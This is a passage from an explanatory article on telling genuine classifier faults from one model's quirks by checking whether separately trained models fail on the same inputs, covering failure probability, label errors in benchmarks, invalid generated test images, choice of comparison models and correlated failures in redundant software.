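# Checking a classifier's mistakes against other models to tell real faults from one model's quirks

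## What the check is for and the reasoning behind it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or images of skin lesions into diagnoses. When a classifier gives a wrong answer on a test, the people responsible for it have to decide what the mistake means. One way is transfer analysis, in which a tester gives the same input to other classifiers, trained separately for the same task, and sees whether they also get it wrong.

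Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, label each one with the answer they believe is right, and run a training procedure. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the system makes a prediction for each example and compares it with the label, and the difference between the two is the loss. To reduce the loss, the procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output, and repeats the process many times.

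A training run is the complete process of turning an untrained network into a finished model. Before the run begins, engineers choose the architecture, which is the number and kinds of layers and how they connect. Much of the rest is random, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. A random number generator produces these, and the random seed is the number that starts the generator. A second run with the same data and architecture but a different seed produces a model with almost the same accuracy and a somewhat different set of mistakes.

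### What one wrong answer leaves open

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) defines a failing test as one where the classifier's answer differs from the correct one. The input is called a failing input, and the classifier on which it was found is the source model. In conventional software, a tester can often trace a wrong output to a line of code. Networks have no equivalent, because a single parameter need not mean anything to a human reader. Dunn and colleagues concede that a fault in a network is hard to define exactly or to attribute to any one cause. A failing input therefore has three possible explanations, each of which calls for a different response.

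The mistake may come from a genuine fault, which is a weakness whose cause affects more than one input and which a fix aimed at that cause would remove. For example, Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the background, with snow for wolves and grass for huskies. Such a classifier will label a husky in the snow "wolf", and it will tend to do the same with the next husky in the snow. Training it on huskies photographed in all sorts of places should fix this. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that models which take in both images and text often repeat exactly the same confusion on new images, so a model that once labels a song sparrow "fox sparrow" may well do it again. The number of failing inputs is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults, since a hundred dogs labelled "cat" may all result from one cause.

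The mistake may also be a quirk, which depends on accidents of one training run and mostly vanishes when the model is retrained. Suppose one model labels a clear photograph of a tabby on a sofa "dog". The engineers retrain with ten new seeds, and nine of the ten new models label it "cat". The classifier has no general problem with tabbies or sofas; the first run happened to put its decision boundary on the wrong side of one picture. The quirk is still a mistake, and it affects users if that particular model is the one in use, but it has no general cause that engineers could fix.

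A mistake may also come from an invalid test input. Some inputs have no clear right answer, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell which animal it shows. Others lie outside the task, such as a fox in a test that offers only "cat" and "dog", or carry the wrong label, such as a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog". In all these cases, the test set needs fixing.

### The failure probability

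What separates a quirk from the other two explanations is how often the mistake would come back if the engineers trained the model again. That frequency has a simple definition. Fix a way of training, draw a model h at random from all the models it could produce, and write y for the correct label of input x. The failure probability is

p(x) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ),

the chance that a model drawn in this way gets x wrong.

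A single trained model shows only whether it got an input right or wrong, so nobody can observe p(x) from it. With enough computing power, though, one can estimate p(x) very closely by training many models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed between runs. The networks were right about 94% of the time on average. They classified test image 776 correctly in only 36.2% of runs, so its p(x) is about 0.64, and image 796 correctly in 60.7%, so its p(x) is about 0.39.

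The same experiment supports attaching the probability to the input. If some runs were simply bad, a network that failed on one image would be more likely to fail on others. Jordan found almost no such correlation after long enough training. The network classified both images correctly in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if failures were independent.

A comparison model is another model trained for the same task and used to see whether it fails on the same inputs. It is one more draw from this process, so by definition it fails on x with probability p(x). The source model's own failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because x was selected for that failure, so the new evidence comes from the comparison models. If three comparison models are independent draws, all three fail with probability p(x)³, which is 73% when p(x) is 0.9 and 0.1% when p(x) is 0.1. Three failures out of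 three therefore favour the higher value by more than 700 to 1, before accounting for how common each sort of input was to begin with.

An invented example shows how that allowance works. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 valid images, with p(x) = 0.9 for 30 hard ones and p(x) = 0.03 for the other 970. The source model will fail on about 27 hard images and 29 easy ones. A comparison model will also fail on about 24 of those 27 hard images, but on only about 1 of the 29 easy ones. About 96% of the images that both models get wrong are therefore hard, compared with about 9% of those that only the source model gets wrong, so a single comparison model separates most of the hard images from the easy ones.

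The images sort this cleanly only because the example has none in the middle. An image like Jordan's number 796 could go in either pile. Real test sets still have large groups at the two ends. Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared many networks on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that all of them were right on 46.0% of the images and all were wrong on 11.5%, beyond what label errors explain. This held across architectures and training settings. The models disagreed on the remaining 42.5%.

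### Which ways of training count

p(x) has no value until someone says which ways of training are in the pool. Jordan varied only seeds. Someone else might also redraw the training data or change the architecture, and the same image can then have a very different p(x).

Data and seeds are separate sources of variation, so a tester who has varied only one may miss differences that the other would reveal. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on random resamplings of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the two models in a pair differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, yet they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of individual molecules. Averaging several networks trained on the same data with different seeds did not reliably reduce the disagreement. However, Miller and Blume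 (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found that seeds can matter as much as data. They retrained models 100 times in each setting, including some that used records of heart-attack patients. For large networks, changing only the seed could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as using a new sample of training data.

Some models barely change when retrained with a different seed. When Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear classifier, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01%, because that kind of training converges to a single best solution. If the models in the pool differ only in seed, p(x) for such a classifier is practically always 0 or 1, so its mistakes recur each time it is retrained, including those that almost any other kind of model would avoid.

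In the husky example, p(x) depends on which models are in the pool. It is high for a husky in the snow among models trained on the same lopsided photographs, but may well be low among models trained on ordinary ones. Both figures are correct, but the first shows whether this way of training produces the mistake, and the second shows whether the usual training for the task does. Anyone who calls a mistake a quirk should say which pool of models they used.

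### The inference and its four assumptions

If several comparison models also fail on x, p(x) is probably high, and the cause is something the models have in common. If most of them get x right, p(x) is probably low for that pool, and a quirk is the more likely explanation. Concluding from a high p(x) that the source model has a genuine fault takes a further step, and the whole argument depends on four assumptions.

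Shared failure is evidence of a real fault only if the input is valid, meaning that its label is correct and the image contains enough information to support it. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found that five network architectures failed together on more skin-lesion images than chance would explain, and then showed a selection of those images to six dermatologists. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the doctors' agreement with the labels was 0.61 for images that every network got right and 0.08 for the shared failures. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, studied an aerial scene of farmland recorded in 204 bands of light. All ten of their architectures got the same 1,156 pixels wrong on every one of five seeds, which is about as high a p(x) as anyone could measure. The researchers trace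 this failure to an ambiguity in the recorded light that no model resolved. Even when models agree on one particular wrong answer, the label may be at fault. In one of the two settings in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), models kept a wrong answer after changes to the image in 61% of cases when most models from other groups had given the same answer, and in 27% when few had. This persistence doesn't rule out a bad label, because models would also keep a correct answer that had been marked wrong.

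The comparison models must be independent enough, or five failures may be little stronger evidence than one. For a given input x, one model's failure must not change another's chance of failing. Models that meet this condition can still fail together across a test set more often than their error rates would suggest, because some inputs are harder than others. The condition breaks when models share training images or a pretrained base, or when one is trained on another's answers. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured how much the errors of different language models overlapped when they sorted political texts, and in one dataset the largest overlaps came from the same model under two different prompts. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), simple classifiers attached to language models judged whether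 claims were true. Pairs from the same model family were both wrong on 8.4% of claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. These figures cannot separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of claims that are hard for every model, but they give no reason to assume that models from different developers are independent.

The comparison models must be competent at the task, because a poor model's ordinary mistakes can look like transfer. In an early experiment, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a linear classifier they had deliberately weakened. It got 21.2% of ordinary training images wrong, and 21.1% of images altered to defeat a much better network. Anyone who saw only the second figure would conclude that a fifth of the failures had transferred, when the alterations had not raised the classifier's error rate.

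Finally, the check requires that nobody used the comparison models to select the inputs. If a tester keeps only the images that models A and B both get wrong, B fails on them because of the filter, so its failure is not evidence about p(x). This can happen unintentionally. For instance, if the makers of a public test set kept the images that a well-known network got wrong, a close relative of that network will do badly on the set for the same reason.

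### Where the idea came from

The reasoning grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually by an optimiser, so that a model misclassifies them. Szegedy and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2013, expected the exact alterations to be accidents of a particular training run. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained a network on one half, and altered test images until that network failed on every one. A differently shaped network trained on the same half failed on 26.2% of the altered images, and a network of the original shape trained on the other half failed on 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size caused 2% to 3% error. When they enlarged the alterations, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused under 3% error. They concluded that the alterations were "not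 a random artifact of learning". The lower error rates of the network trained on the other half also show that much of the effect depended on shared training data.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested whether such mistakes were quirks of individual networks. The researchers trained twelve networks that differed only in their seeds and combined them into one. The group misclassified 87.9% of examples designed to fool a single member, compared with 91.1% of examples designed to fool all twelve. If the weakness belonged to individual networks, the first figure should have been much lower. Models also often gave the same wrong answer, which is same-error transfer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both failed, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers argued that this happens because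 networks behave largely linearly, and linear models trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that different models' decision boundaries are usually closer to each other than to the data, which explains why an example that crosses one boundary tends to cross the other. They then constructed a set of digit images on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. A model can therefore have a real weakness that a given comparison model does not share.

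Security researchers studied transfer because it lets an attacker develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Software testers later used transfer to help interpret failing tests. Dunn and colleagues treated two failing tests as signs of the same fault if the same fix would solve both, and ran their tests on models already hardened against small pixel changes to see which failures remained. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, reused failing inputs across models to avoid generating new ones. They judged a reused set by how many types of fault it exposed in the new model, since many inputs can expose the same type.

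The tester first checks the inputs and their labels, because adding more models cannot fix a bad test. The tester then chooses comparison models and measures the transfer rate for each, which is the share of the source model's failing inputs that the comparison model also gets wrong. This rate is compared with the comparison model's baseline error, its error rate on similar inputs that were not chosen for fooling the source model. High and low transfer rates can both be misread, in different ways, and inputs made by attacking the source model need separate treatment. Finally, the tester confirms the verdict by planting known faults to see whether the check finds them and by testing the failing inputs on repaired models.

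## Checking the inputs and their labels first

If a clear photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", its transfer rate and same-error transfer rate will both be 100%, because every competent classifier will answer "cat" and the test will count each answer as a failure. These rates make the labeling mistake look like a severe fault shared by many models, and the only way to catch the mistake is for someone to look at the picture.

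An image with nothing in it causes a similar problem. If a test contains a square of grey static labelled "cat", models will predict many different categories. With a thousand to choose from, hardly any models will predict "cat" by chance, so this input also appears to transfer.

### How bad labels crowd into the shared failures

A small percentage of wrong labels can account for most of the failures that models share. In an invented example, a test set of 10,000 items has 200 wrong labels, or 2%. A tester runs five good models on the set, and all five models' predictions differ from the label on 180 of the 200 mislabelled items and 49 of the 9,800 correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels therefore account for 180 of the 229 unanimous failures, or 79%.

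All five models fail on 90% of the mislabelled items but on only 0.5% of the rest, so a unanimous failure is 180 times as likely on a mislabelled item. As a result, mislabelled items make up about 79% of the unanimous failures, though they are only 2% of the whole set.

Even if the set had only 50 wrong labels, bad labels would still make up 47% of the unanimous failures at the same failure rates. Better models increase the proportion of bad labels. If improved training cut the 49 real shared failures to 25, the 180 bad labels would remain and make up 88% of the unanimous failures.

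The tester still finds 180 of the 200 wrong labels by checking only 229 of the 10,000 items.

### What audits have found

The clearest evidence comes from question-answering and coding tests for language models, where several teams have rechecked the items that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. The organisers tried each question on several leading models before accepting it, and rejected it if the models got it right. They logged over 70,000 attempts and sent human reviewers about 13,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly.

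This filter lets through hard questions, but also questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one of those correctly is counted as failing. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 5% of the submitted questions, and that models fail on 20% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and about 48 faulty ones get through, so the filter raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 20%. The rule for multiple-choice questions was riskier still, because the organisers kept those on which the models did worse, on average, than random guessing. Models that do worse than guessing tend to pick one particular option that is marked wrong, possibly because it is actually right.

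FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that the audit used an AI search agent and independent specialists to check 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later ran an expert review of a biology, chemistry and health subset and put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so the two audits' results may differ partly because of how they combined opinions.

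Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. Not every repair involved a wrong answer, since the defects they list also include ambiguous wording and notation errors. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Many of the models' apparent mistakes therefore came from errors in the exam. The gains may be inflated, though, because the reviewers used leading models' answers as supporting evidence, which may have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

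OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a coding benchmark. Each task in SWE-bench Verified describes a problem in real software, and the model has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI took the 138 of its 500 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details of the solution that did not matter, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

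These were repeated runs of one model, so they share all of its training. The audit shows that a model's persistent failures can come from the test, but it doesn't measure how failures transfer between separately trained models. It also covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so there is no matching figure for tasks that o3 solved reliably. Still, three experts had reviewed each of these tasks to remove such problems when OpenAI built the set in 2024, so one round of human review was clearly not enough.

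OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. Bad test items can therefore hide failures as well as create them, and a tester who examines only the recorded failures will miss the hidden ones.

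### Wrong labels in standard datasets

Standard test sets for classifiers have lower error rates than these exams, but still high enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm called confident learning picked out suspicious labels, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Removing or correcting them did not change how the models ranked.

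Wrong labels matter more to someone studying a model's failures than to someone who only wants to know which model is best, because they are concentrated among the failures. Suppose 3.3% of the labels are wrong and a model gives the true answer for 97% of images, whether or not the label is right. The model correctly contradicts a wrong label on about 3.2% of all images and makes a real mistake on a correctly labelled image on about 2.9%. More than half of its recorded failures are label errors, even before anyone picks out the failures that several models share.

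Wrong labels also tend to be on images that people find difficult. Li, Fan and colleagues studied this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026), using CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs, each labelled by several people. The researchers gave each image one randomly chosen annotator's answer, which made 5.2% of the labels wrong. Of these wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels.

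This pattern is partly built into the experiment, because the more people misread an image, the more likely a random draw is to pick one of them. But a dataset with one annotator per image works in much the same way, so the figures are a fair guide to its label errors. In 10,000 such images, about 1,270 would be hard by this standard, and roughly a quarter of those would have a wrong label. Among the easier images, about 2% would.

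Software for finding label errors can speed up the search, but a person should decide which labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such detectors and found none that was best in every setting. These detectors score how strongly a model's output disagrees with the label. This is a problem for transfer analysis, because a husky in the snow that every model calls "wolf" will get a high score, just as a mislabelled picture would. A tester who deletes everything the detector flags will delete pictures that reveal real faults along with the mislabelled ones, and the cleaned test set will make the models look better than they are.

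Detectors also miss many of the errors that matter most here. Li and colleagues developed a method that examines how a trained model would have to change to fit each of its training labels better. With one of their models, it found 39% of the wrong labels on the clearer CIFAR-10H images, but only 11% to 18% of those on the hard ones. In their tests, confident learning also flagged 4.6% of the images in a version of CIFAR-100 that they treated as having no wrong labels. It therefore makes sense to use a detector only to choose which images people should look at first.

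### Images made by a machine

Testers often get failing inputs from a program that alters existing images or generates new ones. Nobody looks at these images before they are labeled. The label is what the original image showed or what the program was supposed to draw, so it may not match the result.

*Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) gives an extreme example of how a mismatch in pixel scale can inflate transfer rates. The experiments used three image classifiers, InceptionV3, VGG19 and ResNet50, and an attack that may change each pixel by up to a set amount. A limit of 8 is modest for VGG19 and ResNet50, whose pixel values span 255 units. But InceptionV3 expects values between -1 and 1, so a limit of 8 is four times the full range, and the attack turned the photographs into noise. These images fooled VGG19 and ResNet50 100% of the time. When Lindqvist rescaled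 the limit to suit InceptionV3, the photographs stayed recognizable and the transfer rates fell to 19% and 14%.

A second attack in the same study produced mostly blank images, and between 97% and 100% of them transferred. Anyone who saw only the rates would have mistaken this for a serious weakness shared by the three classifiers, but opening a few of the image files would have revealed the error in a minute. A tester should look at the images before doing anything else, at the size and pixel range that the model receives.

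Most invalid inputs are harder to spot than blank squares. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validity checkers and 220 human assessors. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs as recognisable members of the task's domain, but the inputs did not always keep their intended label. An image can be a valid handwritten digit and still be a 9 where the test expects a 4, so a tester who uses generated images, as Dunn and colleagues did, has to check validity and label separately.

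More recent generators still have this problem. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, generated test images with a neural network, screened them automatically, and then asked people whether the images that passed were plausible examples of their class. Depending on the settings, people accepted 88% to 100% of the clothing images, 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, and 44% to 80% of the handwritten digits. Each figure comes from 25 images, so one image changes it by four points, and small differences between settings mean little. Even so, the lower figures are far too low to justify relying on automatic screening alone.

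Much of this comes from how these generators work. One of the two methods that Merabishvili and colleagues used starts with an image of one class and blends in features of another until the classifier changes its prediction. By then, a 4 may look halfway to a 9, and people may also disagree about which digit it is. Part of the automatic screening relied on the confidence of the classifier under test, which is a poor guide to whether its mistakes are reasonable.

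Pulling the images towards the generator's average output improved their quality. For digits, the share that people accepted rose from 44% without this adjustment to 80% at the best setting, but the accepted images also became more alike. A tester who tunes a generator only for validity may therefore get images that expose fewer kinds of fault.

### How to run the check

The check needs people who can do the task. Almost anyone can label cats and dogs, but skin lesions need dermatologists. The check should happen before the comparison models are run, or at least the annotators shouldn't know those models' results. Otherwise they may be tempted to scrutinise a label only when the models' agreement is inconvenient.

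The tester starts with the failing inputs and adds controls, which are inputs that the source model got right. The controls should come from the same categories and source as the failures. If a generator made the failing images, it should have made the controls too. The tester then shuffles all the inputs so that nobody can guess which images caused a failure.

Each annotator sees the image and the list of categories, and picks one. The tester hides the existing label and the models' answers, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. If there are hundreds of categories, annotators won't read the whole list, so the tester can offer a shorter one that contains the label, the models' answers and a few decoys in random order. Every list must include "unclear" and "none of these". Otherwise annotators have to guess when a photograph is blurred, and the records won't distinguish those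 guesses from confident answers. Some photographs show both a cat and a dog, so annotators should also be able to choose more than one category, and the test should then accept either answer.

Several people should label each image. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a single annotator is wrong on 10% of images, a majority of three on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. In practice, majorities will be wrong more often than this because people, like models, misread the same confusing images. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged SWE-bench Pro task. The engineers had to judge the task themselves before seeing the automated analysis, and they passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further review. The same order of work suits images equally well.

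The tester should write down the rule for combining the answers before seeing any of them, because a looser or stricter rule can change the result a lot, as it did in the organisers' review of Humanity's Last Exam. A workable rule for five annotators is as follows.

| Annotators' answers | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| At least four choose the label on file | Keeps the image as a valid test |
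| At least four choose the same other category | Corrects the label and scores every model again |
| At least four choose "unclear" or "none of these" | Removes the image as invalid |
| Any other result | Asks more annotators or a specialist, and puts the image in a separate ambiguous group if they remain divided |

If a label is corrected and the source model's answer matches the new label, the image was never a failure, and the tester removes it from the analysis. If the source model is wrong under both labels, the image stays in, but a comparison model that seemed to fail on it may turn out to be right. The tester therefore has to recalculate every transfer rate after correcting the labels.

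The control sample shows how much more common bad images and labels are among the failures. Suppose annotators reject the label or the image for 60 of 200 failing inputs (30%) and 8 of 200 controls (4%). Bad tests are then clearly concentrated among the failures. If they had rejected 50 of the controls, the likelier explanation would be that the instructions were confusing or that the whole test set was poor. The controls also reveal bad tests among the inputs the model passed. If the source model passed 9,000 images, a 4% rejection rate means that about 360 of them probably have a bad image or label. A tester who corrects only the labels of failing inputs will overstate the model's accuracy, because this removes only the errors that count against it.

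When there are too many failures to check them all, a random sample will give an estimate of the proportion with bad inputs or labels. With 200 images and a true rate of 30%, the estimate will usually fall within about six percentage points of it. But the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked images are bad. A person should check every input that the tester intends to present as evidence of a fault, especially those that every model gets wrong, because wrong labels are most common among them. The images in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a network misclassified them, were reviewed by hand for this reason.

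### Ambiguous images and the risk of discarding real faults

Discarding every image on which people disagree can remove the images that would reveal the weaknesses the tester is looking for. Of the roughly 1,270 hard images among the 10,000 in CIFAR-10H, about 320 have wrong labels and 950 have right ones, so discarding them all would lose about three good tests for every bad one removed. If models struggle with the same images as people, the 950 may also reveal a large share of the real faults.

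Even a sensible rule will misjudge some good images. Suppose a photograph is labelled correctly but only 70% of people recognise what it shows. The chance that at least four out of five annotators choose the right category is 53%, so nearly half of such photographs will fail the first round. The rule above therefore sends divided cases to more people before rejecting them.

Sometimes a label rests on better evidence than the image. A biopsy can establish what a skin lesion is even if doctors cannot tell from a photograph, and the place where a plant was growing may settle which of two similar species it is. In such cases, disagreement among annotators is weak evidence that the label is wrong. The dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study had low agreement with the labels of the shared failures, which could mean that the labels were wrong, or that they were correct but the lesions were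 hard to recognise by eye.

For a label of this kind, the tester still has to find out whether the image contains enough information to support it. People may overlook a pattern that a model can use. If another model, trained separately and without these images, gets them right much more often than chance, the information is there, so the source model's mistakes can't be blamed on missing information. If neither people nor any available model can label the images correctly, the tester can't yet tell whether the images lack the information or they have all overlooked it.

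Those images belong in the ambiguous group, which the tester should keep and report. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 unsettled questions, noting why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. The tester can then give a range for the share of shared failures that are mistakes on valid inputs. If all the models fail on 100 inputs, of which 40 are valid, 35 invalid and 25 ambiguous, that range is 40% to 65%.

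Some unclear images also matter in practice. A car's camera will sometimes record fog or darkness, and its makers need to know what the classifier does when even a person couldn't identify the object ahead. A transfer check cannot show this, because these images have no correct category to compare the models' answers with. A separate test is needed to measure whether the classifier's confidence drops when an image is too poor to judge.

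## Choosing the comparison models

Once the inputs are sound, the tester must choose which models to run them on. An "independently trained" model can be anything from the same script rerun with a new seed to a model that another company built from other data. The choice matters because a cause shared by all the models will make them all fail, and adding more models with the same flaw can't reveal that cause.

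### What can differ between two models

The table lists the comparison models from least to most independent. Each row includes the changes from the rows above, so a model with new training data also has a new seed, architecture and training method. Pretraining is training on a huge general collection of text or images before engineers adapt the model to the task.

| What the tester changes | What shared failure makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
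|---|---|---|
| Seed | Bad luck in one training run | The architecture, training method, data or pretraining, or the input itself |
| Architecture | A peculiarity of one network design | Training method, data, pretraining, the input |
| Training method | A side effect of one way of training | Data, pretraining, the input |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one training set | Flaws common to both training sets, pretraining, the input |
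| Pretraining | A weakness inherited from one pretrained model | Weaknesses of current machine learning in general, the input |
| People instead of models | A weakness that only machines have | An unclear image, a wrong label, or a mistake that people make too |

A tester who runs models from several rows can see which change makes the failures stop. For example, ten reseeded copies of the wolf-and-husky classifier and other architectures trained on the same photographs might all label a husky in the snow "wolf". If models trained on different photographs label it correctly, the original photographs are the likely cause.

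Retraining with a new seed is the easiest option for anyone who has the training code, but for some classifiers, like Jordan's linear one, it reveals almost nothing. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained ten copies each of several kinds of classifier on artificial data in which about 15% of the labels were wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, involves no randomness, so copies with the same training data never disagreed. When each copy had its own sample of data, two copies disagreed on 29.5% of inputs. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, two copies disagreed on 8.0% of inputs with new seeds and 17.0% with new data.

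A new architecture helps more if it is a different kind of model, not just a larger version of the same one. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several classifiers on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and compared their errors on 500 others. Two methods based on decision trees made strongly correlated errors. So did two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. Li, Sarna and Lin didn't try to make the models accurate, so these correlations may not hold for accurate ones. In a similar test on financial news, errors were more widely correlated among language models from different developers. They attribute this to the models' shared transformer architecture, though overlapping pretraining text could have the same effect.

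The training method can determine how much harm a bad training label does. It includes how the engineers measure loss, how they adjust the parameters, and whether they alter the training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them. In Nikolaou's experiment, a single full-depth decision tree fitted almost every wrong label and had a test error of 28.0%. A random forest, which averages many such trees, had an error of 15.4% with the same training data, and no classifier could have got below 15.0%. Many of the tree's mistakes would therefore look like a fault in the data, even though a different training method would have avoided them.

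To vary the training data between models, testers need to use separate examples, not just reshuffle the same ones. Testers often have five models left over from cross-validation, in which each model trains on four fifths of the data. These make poor comparison models because any wrongly labelled example was in four of the five training sets, and four models may repeat the mistake it causes. Nikolaou recommends splitting the data into non-overlapping halves. Each model then trains on fewer examples, so the tester has to allow for a higher baseline error.

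Even separate datasets can have the same flaw if people labelled them in the same way. Suppose annotators mark 30% of harmless skin lesions as cancerous and never mark cancerous ones as harmless. By Nikolaou's formula, a model that learns these labels well will classify a lesion as cancerous whenever the true chance of cancer is above 29%, although a cut-off of 50% would give the fewest errors. Two hospitals whose annotators do this could collect different photographs and still produce models that fail on the same lesions.

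Pretraining is the hardest thing to vary, because few organisations can afford to do it and many draw on the same public sources. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines using AI models to check other models' work, points out that two vendors' models may have learned from overlapping public text, so a difference in vendor is weak evidence of different pretraining.

People have the least in common with the models, and the annotators who checked the inputs have already given their answers. If the annotators easily recognise an image that every model gets wrong, the image is clear enough and the models are at fault. But people are not fully independent of the label, because other people usually assigned it and may have made the same mistake.

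Shared software can cause even very different models to make the same mistakes. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported one table of constants. An error in the table made both checks wrong in the same way, so comparing them could never reveal it. Similarly, a script that swaps the red and blue channels of every image would cause shared errors in a set of classifiers, however differently engineers had trained them. The tester should load each model with its own developer's preprocessing code and confirm that the model reaches its published accuracy.

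### Why independent models still fail together

Suppose the tester has two models that really are independent draws from the same pool. On a given input x, both fail with probability p(x)². To get the rate for a whole test set, one averages this over the inputs. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

Pr(both fail) = (mean of p(x))² + variance of p(x).

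Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this rule for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently, so that two would rarely fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee's equivalent of p(x) is the share of all possible programmers, rather than training runs, whose program would fail on input x. Unless that share is the same for practically every input, its variance is above zero and the programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

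An invented test set shows how large the effect can be. Suppose p(x), the probability that a model errs on input x, is 0.5 for 10% of the inputs and about 0.056 for the rest, and that the models err independently on each input. Each model then errs on 10% of the inputs overall. If p(x) were the same for every input, two models would both err on 1% of inputs. Here they both err on 2.78%, so a second model errs on 27.8% of the inputs the first gets wrong. A third model errs on about 46% of the inputs the other two both get wrong. The extra overlap arises only because the same inputs are hard for every model, and 90% of the errors two models share are on the hard tenth of the test set.

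The variance is a problem for a designer of backup systems, but a tester needs it. Without it, a new model would be equally likely to misclassify any input, and running more models would reveal nothing. The variance also means that a correlation between two models' errors doesn't show that the models are related. In the example, the correlation is 0.20 even though each model is drawn independently.

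When the source model and the comparison model come from different pools, each pool has its own failure probability for every input. The chance that both models fail is the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance between the pools' failure probabilities, which is higher when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard for the comparison pool too, but a different tenth. The comparison model still errs on 10% of inputs overall, but it fails on only 8.0% of the source model's failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods lowers the chance that the programs fail together.

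### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million further tests and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

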